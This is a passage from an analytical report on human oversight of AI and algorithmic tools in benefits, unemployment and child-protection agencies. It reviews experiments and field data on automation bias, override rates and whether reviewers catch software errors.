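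The last two columns approximate the terms in the yield formula. When the advice was wrong, caseworkers answered correctly 19 percent of the time, which corresponds to the detection rate multiplied by the share of detected errors corrected. Some caseworkers may have noticed that a suggestion was wrong but then picked another wrong answer. When the advice was correct, they answered wrongly 27 percent of the time. Each of these errors was a wrongful override, because each question had only one right answer.

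Under the break-even rule from the previous section, these rates mean that a caseworker's judgment would improve on copying the chatbot only if more than about 59 percent of its suggestions were wrong. On the four easy questions, the threshold falls to about a third. Real chatbots are wrong less often than that. One that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles got 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions right, and 76 percent when the researchers asked them in open-ended form.

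Caseworkers in the experiment did better with the chatbot than without it, but worse than the chatbot alone. The tool therefore looks useful to a nonprofit deciding whether to give it to staff. But the experiment does not support "human in the loop" designs that count on staff to catch the software's mistakes, because adding staff made the results worse.

The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not differ significantly with the chatbot's quality. Agreement depended more on the person, since caseworkers who had agreed more often earlier in the test were more likely to agree again.

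Wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on the four questions where the answer depended on the client's circumstances, such as age combined with disability. Caseworkers got 33 percent of these right without help and 7 percent when the chatbot was wrong. The sample is tiny, but unusual household circumstances are often the reason agencies want a human reviewer.

In most of the other questions, the researchers changed the client's age or gender without changing the right answer. These changes did not significantly affect caseworkers' accuracy, with or without a chatbot, so there is no sign that caseworkers trusted the advice more for one group than another. The researchers did not vary ethnicity.

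The test differed from ordinary work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Caseworkers couldn't consult a manual or a colleague, which probably made them worse at catching errors. They also didn't have to write their own prompts, and experts had picked the clearest correct suggestions, which probably made the chatbot more useful. About half of the questions resembled situations they met in daily work. Gosciak and colleagues did not report separate results for wrong advice that would cost a client money and wrong advice that would lead to an overpayment. When a nonprofit caseworker wrongly tells someone that she doesn't qualify, the person may never apply, so no agency records the error.

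### The Colorado trial and its two comparison groups

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a different kind of help on staff who do decide claims. They worked with Colorado's labor department and the US Department of Labor on unemployment insurance. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends one or both follow-up questions before deciding. This fact-finding can take weeks, and a missing question can lead to a wrongful payment or denial.

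The researchers built a tool that reads the initial claim and suggests topics to pursue. The adjudicator picks topics or adds instructions, and the tool drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. The tool does not recommend a decision. To keep claimants' data inside the agency's computing environment, the researchers used a small open model, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that they had trained on questions written by experienced adjudicators. This model is far weaker than current ones.

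The agency selected eight adjudicators, who worked through historical claims from people who had quit their jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the tool, and the adjudicators switched every week. The researchers planned for four adjudicators to handle each of 200 claims, two with the tool and two without it. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts.

Software recorded how long each draft took and how many questions it contained. To judge quality, six members of the agency's quality-assurance team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. The pairs also included the questions the agency had originally sent about the claim and the model's unedited drafts.

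All eight adjudicators rated the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two said they would use it sometimes. Half thought it saved them time.

The measurements were less favorable. Adjudicators finished drafts only 4 seconds faster on average with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their drafts averaged 4.3 questions with the tool, up from 3.8 without it, which may mean more thorough fact-finding or just more work for the claimant. The reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with the tool and those written without it.

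However, reviewers preferred the model's unedited draft to the historical record in 54 percent of comparisons, preferred the historical record in 31 percent, and judged the rest equal. This result comes from only 90 comparisons and is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.1). An agency that ran only this comparison and a staff survey could have concluded that the tool was a success.

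But the adjudicators' drafts also beat the historical records when they worked without AI. Reviewers preferred the unaided drafts in 56 percent of comparisons and the historical records in 26 percent, and this result was statistically much stronger. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the chosen adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, that it may have helped to have no backlog and a screen that gathered the relevant facts in one place, or that the adjudicators may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

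Suppose that, on a hypothetical 100-point scale, the old questionnaires would score 60 and the trial adjudicators score 75 both with the tool and without it. Comparing adjudicators who used the tool with the old questionnaires would suggest that it added 15 points, when unaided adjudicators in the same trial did just as well. Only the comparison within the trial isolates the tool's effect, because both groups had the same time, screen and attention.

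Comparison with the unaided group, however, only shows what the tool adds for experienced people working without pressure, who may have little room to improve. In a recession, when an agency hires hundreds of new adjudicators and claims pile up, unaided decisions may look more like those in the historical records. Magesh and colleagues think the tool would help then, which is plausible, but they did not test it under those conditions.

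They also found that two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics wrote better drafts with it. Without the tool, these two did worse than their colleagues, but with it the gap disappeared. The researchers take this as a sign that AI could make decisions depend less on who handles the claim. Two people are very little evidence for that, especially since the researchers grouped the adjudicators by their answers to a survey after the trial.

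The trial found no evidence of automation bias or under-reliance. Adjudicators left 22 percent of the model's drafts unchanged and discarded about 1 percent. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own, so in Colorado, unlike in Los Angeles, people improved on the AI's work. One likely reason is that the adjudicators were editing a kind of document they wrote every week, whereas many of the Los Angeles caseworkers didn't know the rules they faced.

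The trial offers limited evidence about whether reviewers catch errors. The researchers did not plant any wrong suggestions, so they could not measure a detection rate. They measured which questionnaire the reviewers preferred, but did not follow the claims to see whether better questions led to fewer wrong decisions. An adjudicator who is good at improving a clumsy question may still accept a false statement about the law.

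### Do people defer more to software than to other people?

Researchers commonly test for automation bias in two ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions. Gosciak and colleagues compared people who saw wrong advice with people who saw none. Other researchers give everyone the same advice but tell some that it came from software and others that it came from a person. If both groups follow the advice equally, believing it came from software did not make people more likely to follow it, although both groups may be deferring too much.

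Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, used the second test in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about schoolteachers' employment. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that could conflict with it. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, the first with 605 citizens, the second with 904 citizens and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

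The second experiment also tested selective adherence. Citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they may have been unusually alert to discrimination because the third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. That explanation is reasonable but hard to verify, since the experiment had no group of civil servants from before the scandal. Professional training could also explain the difference.

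### Large errors in an estimation task

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared responses to human and algorithmic advice and directly measured how people correct mistakes. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland in 2021, mostly students, and asked them to predict how American high school students had ranked on a math test. Participants saw a short profile of each student, including family background, favorite subject and college plans, along with an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The two estimates for a student never differed by more than two percentile points, so participants were reacting to the source of the advice, not its quality.

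One group of 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged. The other 184 could adjust it, and did so in 63 percent of cases. Their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the typical error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Even so, these participants were more confident in their predictions than those who could not change anything.

Participants were worst at fixing the largest errors. Sele and Chugunova counted an estimate as a large error if it was at least 26 points from the student's real rank. Participants adjusted 60 percent of these estimates and 64 percent of the others. When they made an adjustment, they moved the estimates with large errors by 9.6 points on average and the others by 11.3. They were as likely to adjust the model's estimates as the human ones, though they changed the model's by a little less.

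The participants had little chance to stop the worst mistakes, as human oversight is usually expected to do, because they saw only the profile, which the model had already used. A large error typically means that a student did much better or worse than the profile would suggest, and nothing on the screen could show that. A benefits reviewer is in the same position when she has only the data that the software processed. If she also has a pay stub or has spoken to the applicant, a large error may be the easiest kind to spot, but this experiment did not test whether she would catch it.

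The participants also received no feedback on their accuracy during the task, although they earned more money for better predictions. Benefit reviewers often get no feedback either. But the experiment differs greatly from eligibility work, where an error often means that someone broke a written rule, because participants could not have worked out the student's true rank from any rule.

### Professionals who followed a discriminatory AI

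A benefits system can also be wrong because it uses a trait it should ignore. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether people would correct this kind of error. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favored men. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either for a job or for a loan. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third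 had the generic AI.

The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had. They warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each trait had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. These professionals still followed the generic AI as often as the others followed the fair AI, and human oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

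The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians Italian ones. Gaudeul and colleagues report that people overrode the fair AI in ways that suited their own preferences. Overall, however, the professionals' choices matched their stated preferences about as closely with an AI as without one.

The generic AI may not have been wrong in the way the chatbot's suggestions were. Its predictions matched the applicants' results in about 91 or 92 percent of cases, compared with about 85 percent for the fair version, though the researchers did not check either on a separate set of people. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, so someone who noticed the discrimination still had a reason to follow the advice. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests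 ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

A benefit agency should therefore not assume that a warning about bias will protect applicants. But people have more discretion in hiring and lending than under most eligibility rules. A caseworker who can cite a law forbidding the use of nationality has stronger grounds to override automated advice than a recruiter who only feels uneasy about it.

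### Comparing the experiments

The studies define errors differently, so the last two columns of this table can't be ranked from best to worst:

| Study | Participants | Task | Error shown | Detection | Wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | 125 nonprofit caseworkers | SNAP questions with a chatbot | Plausible wrong answers | 19% answered correctly despite wrong advice | 27% answered wrongly despite correct advice |
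| Magesh and colleagues | 8 unemployment adjudicators | Drafting follow-up questions | None planted | Not measured | Not measured; 1% of drafts discarded |
| **Alon-Barkat and Busuioc** | 1,509 citizens and 1,345 civil servants | Decisions about teachers | Advice that other information could contradict | No extra deference to an algorithm over an expert | Not measured |
| Sele and Chugunova | 292 people, mostly students | Predicting test ranks | Estimates at least 26 points off | 60% of large errors adjusted, not always correctly | 64% of better estimates adjusted; average accuracy fell |
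| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 hiring and banking professionals | Choosing applicants | Use of gender and nationality | Discriminatory AI followed as often as the fair one | Some overrides of the fair AI reflected personal preferences |

Only the first two experiments concern benefits, and in neither did participants decide whether a claimant was eligible. Both used language models that newer ones have surpassed. This matters less than it might for the Los Angeles results, because the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves. An agency with a better model would be closer to the experiment's high-accuracy conditions, where caseworkers lost the most by rejecting correct advice. But a better model's mistakes might be subtler than GPT-4o's, and we can't tell from the experiment how people would handle them.

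### Why automation bias and under-reliance occur together

The Los Angeles caseworkers showed both automation bias and under-reliance in the same test. They accepted wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered alone, and they rejected correct ones on questions where they needed help.

Both faults follow if a reviewer can't tell which outputs are wrong. Take a reviewer who accepts 70 percent of what the software proposes, whether it is right or not. She sees 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. She accepts 70 of the wrong ones, which looks like automation bias, and rejects 270 of the 900 correct ones, which looks like under-reliance. Her manager could tell her to trust the software more, or less, but that would only exchange one kind of mistake for the other:

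| Share of outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| **70%** | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| **90%** | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| **100%** | 100 | 0 | 100 |

(This assumes that she puts right every wrong output she rejects, which is generous.)

When software is correct in 900 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate makes fewer mistakes the more she accepts. She makes the fewest by accepting everything, but then she is no longer reviewing. She can improve on the software only if she accepts correct outputs much more often than wrong ones. For example, if she catches 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and rejects 18 of the 900 correct ones, the final decisions contain 58 mistakes instead of 100.

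More generally, let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* the chance that she accepts a correct output and *s* the chance that she accepts a wrong one. Her share of mistakes is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If she can't tell the two apart, *r* equals *s*, and a change in her general level of trust moves both together. Better judgment means raising *r*, lowering *s*, or both.

The Los Angeles results fit this account fairly well. The caseworkers' view of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy, and their willingness to agree depended largely on habit. Inattention is unlikely to explain this, because although 37 percent failed the attention check, those who passed showed much the same pattern. The Swiss participants also had no way to identify the worst estimates.

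On the easy questions, three in four caseworkers answered correctly without a chatbot, but fewer than one in three did when the chatbot was wrong. Ignorance of the rules can't explain that drop. Many caseworkers probably knew enough to reject the suggestion but didn't trust their knowledge enough to disagree. Knowledge and the willingness to act on it may therefore need separate attention. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also found that wrong AI support affected people's judgments of criminal defendants, in experiments that varied whether the support came before or after participants made their own judgment.

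The account also doesn't cover the hiring and banking professionals. They knew that their AI used gender and nationality, and could see on the screen how it did so. Their problem was more likely motive, or not knowing whether they were supposed to object. Making errors easier to recognize would do little to help such reviewers.

Selective adherence may begin when reviewers lack better evidence. A reviewer who has no good way to judge a fraud flag may rely on whether the applicant seems like someone who would commit fraud. Her decisions would then vary with the applicant, but for the wrong reason. Child-protection workers, by contrast, sometimes have information about a family that the software lacks, which gives them a better reason to disagree with it.

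For a benefit agency, the effect of reviewers' trust depends on what the software recommends. If it recommends approval, a trusting reviewer lets inclusion errors through, while a suspicious reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad will deny some people who qualify. If it recommends denial, the trusting reviewer leaves exclusion errors in place, and the suspicious one approves some people who are ineligible. Telling reviewers to "be skeptical of the AI" could therefore prevent wrongful denials when the software recommends denial but cause them when it recommends approval.

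## Overrides in working agencies

An agency seldom knows which of its software's outputs are wrong, but it can easily count how often staff change one. This override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers change 1 percent of outputs, the software may be right nearly every time, or the reviewers may be accepting almost anything.

Take two invented agencies, each with 10,000 outputs and 100 overrides:

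| | Accurate software, alert staff | Poor software, passive staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outputs** | 100 | 2,000 |
| **Wrong outputs overridden** | 90 | 60 |
| **Correct outputs overridden** | 10 | 40 |
| **Override rate** | 1% | 1% |
| **Share of wrong outputs corrected** | 90% | 3% |
| **Errors left after review** | 20 | 1,980 |

(This assumes that whoever overrides a wrong output replaces it with the right one.)

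Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override and *w* the share of correct outputs that they override. Then

override rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

The agency knows the left side of the equation but none of the three terms on the right. The override rate still limits *h*, which cannot exceed that rate divided by *p* even if every override is justified. At the second agency, where a fifth of outputs are wrong, a 1 percent override rate means staff corrected at most 5 percent of the errors.

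### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a computer score to sort every unemployed person into one of three "assistance profiles". *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the 24-question questionnaire behind the score. Each answer added between 0 and 8 points. People with more than 22 points went into the second profile, and people with more than 59 into the third. Being a woman added 1 point, registering mainly to get health insurance added 4, and wanting training added none.

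The profile decided what help a person could get. The first profile offered mainly job placement, and the second gave access to the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidized jobs. People in the third profile, between 300,000 and 400,000 a year, had almost no access to the regular programs, but they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. Wrongly assigning people to the third profile therefore excluded those who wanted training but suited those who only wanted the insurance.

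Clerks could change the profile if they entered a justification in the system. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports ministry data showing that clerks accepted 99.4 percent of the computer's profiles in the first half-year. Of the clerks, 51.7 percent never changed a profile, and 32 percent of job centers recorded no changes. The researchers think overrides probably became more common in later years.

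Clerks changed 0.6 percent of the profiles, so if 5 percent were wrong, they corrected at most 12 percent of the errors. They could have corrected at least half only if no more than 1.2 percent of the profiles were wrong. It is hard to believe that the tool was that accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that it used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and used a formula that the designers had fitted to their prior assumptions instead of their test results. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) summarizes problems that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found. In most of the job centers the office inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. These findings don't give an error rate, because nobody has a list of correct profiles to compare with the computer's.

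The clerks had practical reasons to accept the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The rules also gave unemployed people no way to contest a profile, so a clerk who accepted a wrong one was unlikely to hear about it.

In 2019 the researchers surveyed one employee at each of 190 job centers and asked what they did when the computer's result seemed wrong. Eighteen percent said they always corrected it, 40 percent usually did, 9 percent did about half the time, 24 percent usually left it alone and 9 percent never corrected it. So a third let most of the results they doubted stand. In the terms of the yield formula, these employees detected an error (or thought they had) but usually didn't correct it, so training them to spot more errors would have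 changed few profiles.

The official count also misses some disagreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it openly but had ways around it. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes clerks who adjusted the profile to what the client wanted. A clerk could, for instance, choose a different answer from the 22 listed obstacles to finding work. The software would then calculate the profile she had in mind, and the statistics would show that she had accepted it. Some clients did the same. The questionnaire leaked online, and according to Flaszyńska, people who wanted the third profile learned which answers to give.

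An override could not fix every problem staff saw. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centers, 87.8 percent said the law attached an unsuitable range of help to the profiles. For example, a clerk may agree that a client has very poor job prospects but think a course would help him. The third profile is correct by the tool's definition, but it rules out the course. The clerk can either leave him without the course or enter a profile she believes is false.

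*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, sorts the influences on clerks' oversight into four types: policy, organization, professionalism and technology. It criticizes earlier research for focusing on the limits of human cognition. The Polish record supports that criticism, because time pressure, fear of supervisors and the justification requirement could all produce a low override rate even among clerks who judge cases well.

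The scheme ended because of a legal challenge on a different issue. The Human Rights Commissioner brought the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing that parliament, not the government, should have defined which data the tool could use. The Tribunal agreed in June 2018. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centers stopped assigning profiles on June 15. They kept the questionnaire as an optional aid for interviews, and Flaszyńska notes that the ministry left the formula behind its scales unchanged.

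### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Child protection agencies have better field data on overrides than benefit agencies do. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate families reported for possible abuse or neglect, a software fault let researchers work out which scores the system had miscalculated.

The county introduced a risk score in August 2016. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The software converts each estimate to a number from 1 to 20 and shows the call worker the highest number for any child in the family. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

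For some time the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts that the models use, so workers saw scores based on a partly blank history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compares this "shown" score with an "assessed" score, which the researchers recalculated from the corrected data. The two were usually equal or close. Some differences had causes other than the error, such as a change in who the suspected perpetrator was. The study covers decisions made from January 2015 to December 2017 on 11,802 reports. It excludes reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports on families already under investigation, in which workers had no choice to make.

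The fault made a test possible because families with the same number on the screen had different assessed scores. If workers simply followed the screen, they would investigate these families at the same rate:

| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| **Shown score 11–15, assessed score higher** | Almost 60% |
| **Shown score 11–15, all others** | About 30% |
| **Shown as mandatory** | 66% |
| **Shown as mandatory, but should not have been** | 57% |

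Workers were about twice as likely to investigate when the shown score was too low. Families who should have had the mandatory label were investigated at roughly the same rate whatever score was shown, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The workers took the tool into account to some extent. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose different families. Among families whose assessed score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

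Workers did less well when the score was too high. They declined to investigate 43 percent of the families wrongly given the mandatory label, compared with 34 percent of all families given it, and each time the worker had to persuade a supervisor. But they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labeled families. At lower scores, overestimates made little difference to what workers did. Workers may have handled underestimates better because the fault often erased real events. A worker who opens the file can see a past investigation that is missing from the score, but nothing in the file would stand out in the same way when a score is too high.

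People sometimes catch errors better in one direction and sometimes in the other. The paper cites research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing clerical mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offenses they were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low. A single override rate would hide this difference, as it would in a benefit office where staff corrected overpayments but not underpayments.

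The assessed score is a weak standard for the right decision because it is still a prediction, made from records that the workers could open themselves. When they agreed with it more than with the score on the screen, they were recovering information that the fault had hidden. This does not show that they could catch mistakes in the model itself. If the model, working properly, gave a family too high a score because of an old and irrelevant police record, the assessed score would contain the same mistake, and a worker who sensibly disregarded that score would appear to have made an error.

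The results of the investigations offer a partial check on the workers' decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was lower than it should have been, compared with 15 percent of the others. So the workers seem to have picked families who needed attention, at least in the agency's judgment. There is no such check for the families they did not investigate.

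The researchers could not vary the conditions of work, so they could only suggest why the workers did well. The workers had heard the call and could search the original records. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed. New workers who have always had a score might rely on it more, but the study could not test this. The display also did not explain the score. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to open the file.

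### Overrides and racial disparities

Override rates can also differ between groups. According to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap in detention grew. Such a difference can exist without changing the overall override rate.

The Allegheny workers did not show this pattern. After they began using the tool, they investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. Among families whose assessed score called for the mandatory label, they investigated more reports about both groups, with a slightly larger increase for white children. Poverty in the family's neighborhood made no visible difference.

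*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compares four years of the county's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The workers reduced the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children from the algorithm's 20 percent to 9 percent. In interviews, the workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limits.

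The first study compares workers' decisions before and after they got the tool and finds little change, while the second compares workers using the tool with the tool alone and finds a large difference. A county deciding whether to let the algorithm act alone needs the second comparison. But a narrower racial gap doesn't prove that workers investigated the right families, since they could also narrow it by overlooking Black children in danger or investigating white families without good reason.

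### A randomized trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial at a child-protection agency in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681. The trial randomly assigned which families' cases came with the tool, so it avoids the main weakness of the Allegheny study. It also tracks the children's health, so its measure of a good decision does not depend on the algorithm.

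In this county, three or four teams meet each weekday morning to review new reports. Each team has about five members, drawn from a pool of roughly 170 during the trial, and at least one supervisor leads it. One person typically looks up records while another writes notes in a shared document. The team then decides whether to send an investigator, which it does for about 30 percent of reports.

For families in the treatment group, the team could also open a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the child will enter foster care within two years. A fairly simple model, a logistic regression, calculates the score using only past child-welfare records that the workers could already see. The teams did not have to open or follow the score, and no score triggered a compulsory investigation. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

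The main result was that later hospital admissions for injury were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the tool. An index of harm, which combines several kinds of hospital record associated with abuse and neglect, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This average change is small, but it came from the top 1 percent of the harm distribution. The teams achieved it without investigating more families overall. They investigated more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health.

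Hospital records miss abuse that does not bring a child to hospital, and they depend on parents' decisions to seek care and doctors' decisions to provide it. Random assignment keeps these limits from biasing the comparison as long as the tool did not itself change who went to hospital. A change in paperwork would not easily explain the drop in injuries.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large with the tool, but these reductions were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children much more often than others, even after the researchers accounted for underlying risk. With it, they investigated significantly fewer Black children with low scores, and the researchers could not detect an offsetting increase in harm. However, they could easily have missed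 a modest increase because only 4 percent of the children were Black.

### What the workers knew that the tool did not

The tool scored families on their history with the agency. The teams also had the new allegation, criminal justice records and details that colleagues remembered or had noted during earlier investigations. For example, a teacher's report that a violent former partner had moved back in would not affect the score.

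Grimon and Mills analyzed the notes that teams wrote during their discussions. Teams with the tool appear to have paid more attention to family structure and to how a family's circumstances had changed compared with its history. The benefits were greatest in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together the history, so they could think about what was new. This is plausible, but the notes show only what teams wrote down, and the trial did not separately vary how much history teams had to read.

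Teams with the tool did not investigate more high-scoring children. They may not have under-relied on it, because the score measures risk, and the agency needs to know where a visit will prevent harm. Suppose one child has a 30 percent chance of injury without a visit and 28 percent with one, perhaps because the family already gets every available service. Another child's chance is 12 percent without a visit and 4 percent with one. The first child is at higher risk, but visiting the second prevents four times as many injuries on average, so a team with one investigator to send should override the ranking and visit the second child.

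The law and practical constraints ruled out an experimental group without human decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated in two ways whether the algorithm would have done better alone. They put bounds on how it would have performed, and they tested whether teams would have done better if they had relied on the score a little more. Both estimates favor the teams with the tool, on children's safety and on equity. These estimates are less reliable than the hospital results because they depend on assumptions about decisions that nobody made.

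### Why the field results differ from the laboratory studies

The results differ partly because the studies compared different things. The Los Angeles caseworkers also did better with a chatbot than without one, but they did worse than the chatbot alone. The child-protection trial did not directly measure the second comparison.

The jobs also differed. People in the laboratory studies often had no more information than the software, or did not know the rule they had to apply. The child-protection workers had another source of evidence, and many had years of practice in using it. The advice differed too, since a score of 14 does not tell a team what to decide, while a chatbot that states a wrong rule gives a complete answer. The Colorado teams discussed each case together, and the tool improved equity more in larger teams, though the size and makeup of teams did not vary at random.

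The studies differ in all of these ways at once, so none of these explanations has been tested separately. Which results get published may also matter a little. Grimon and Mills mention a concurrent trial of a similar tool in another agency, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted that trial and left it too small to measure effects on children.

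The results apply only partly to benefits. A child-protection agency can't visit every family, so it has to rank them, and a better ranking helps even if the number of visits stays the same. SNAP eligibility does not depend on how much good the money would do, and an office is supposed to approve every household that qualifies. The closest match in a benefit office is choosing which files to check before payment, because staff time is limited and a reviewer may have information that the risk model lacks.

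### Differences between SNAP caseworkers

An agency's average override rate also combines the decisions of officials who may treat the same case very differently. Comparing two caseworkers' approval rates usually proves little, because one may get harder cases. But if the office assigns cases roughly at random, both should get a similar mix over many cases, so a lasting difference comes from the officials.

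*The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work* (Cook and East, 2023) uses this kind of assignment among SNAP caseworkers to study how food assistance affects employment. The method works only because some caseworkers approve more applicants than others, so whether a borderline household gets help can depend on who handles its case.

An agency can use differences in caseworkers' approval rates to calculate a minimum number of errors without checking any cases. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 similar applications, and one approves 700 while the other approves 800. If 750 households in each group are eligible, the first caseworker must have denied at least 50 eligible households and the second must have approved at least 50 ineligible ones. If 800 in each group are eligible, the first made at least 100 wrongful denials and the second may have made no mistakes. However many are eligible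 in each group, the two caseworkers together made at least 100 errors.

The floor does not distinguish wrongful approvals from wrongful denials. An office that tells the lenient caseworker to match the strict one might prevent 100 wrongful approvals or cause 100 wrongful denials, and its approval statistics would look the same in either case. Overrides present the same problem. If two caseworkers see similar outputs and one overrides 2 percent while the other overrides 12 percent, at least one is handling some outputs wrongly, but only a check against the facts of the cases can show which.

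## What reviewers know about applicants

The child-protection teams in Colorado had information that the risk score left out. A neighbor, a village chief or a caseworker who has met an applicant may also have such information. It improves a decision only if it is accurate and missing from the data, and the reviewer reports it honestly.

### What a neighbor's report adds to a score

Suppose a formula gives each of 1,000 households a 40 percent chance of being poor, and 400 of them are poor. The agency asks one neighbor about each household, and the neighbors judge correctly 70 percent of the time. If they all report honestly, they will call 280 of the 400 poor households poor, along with 180 of the other 600. Of the 460 households they name, 280 are poor, so an honest report of "poor" raises the chance from 40 to about 61 percent.

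If half of the neighbors instead say "poor" whatever they believe, perhaps because they like the family or want to avoid a quarrel, the neighbors name 340 of the poor households and 390 of the others. A report of "poor" then raises the chance that a household is poor to only about 47 percent. An agency that pays any household more likely than not to be poor would act on the earlier report but not on this one.

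A report of "not poor" is as informative as before, because only honest neighbors make it. It lowers the chance that the applicant is poor to about 22 percent in both cases, but the agency now receives it half as often.

In general, let *t* be the chance that a reviewer calls a poor household poor, and *f* the chance that she calls a non-poor household poor. Her report multiplies the odds by *t*/*f*:

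odds after the report = odds before × *t*/*f*

The ratio is 0.70/0.30, or 2.3, for the honest neighbors and 0.85/0.65, or 1.3, for the mixed group. A ratio of 1 would mean the report adds no information.

The ratio has to be measured among households with the same score. A neighbor who judges poverty by whether a house has a tin roof may be right 70 percent of the time across the village, but if the formula already gives the roof its proper weight, her report adds almost no information. A neighbor who knows that a household's son abroad has stopped sending money could add a lot, even if she is a worse judge of poverty in general.

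### Villagers compared with formulas

Most of the evidence on what neighbors know comes from studies of community-based targeting, in which local leaders or residents select the beneficiaries. These studies usually test people as a replacement for a formula, with some villages using each method. They show how well people can identify the poor, but not how much people would improve a list that a formula had already produced.

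The best-known experiment, reported in *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), took place in 640 Indonesian villages. Some villages used a proxy means test, some held meetings at which villagers ranked everyone from richest to poorest, and some used a hybrid that combined a community ranking with verification by the test. The researchers counted people as poor if they consumed less than $2 a day, adjusted for local prices. By that standard, the community ranking and the hybrid were both somewhat worse at identifying the poor than the test alone, though the difference was too small to affect poverty much in a typical program.

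The hybrid is the closest of the three to a review system, but it reverses the usual order by using the formula to check the villagers' judgments. We therefore can't infer from its result what would happen if villagers corrected the formula's list.

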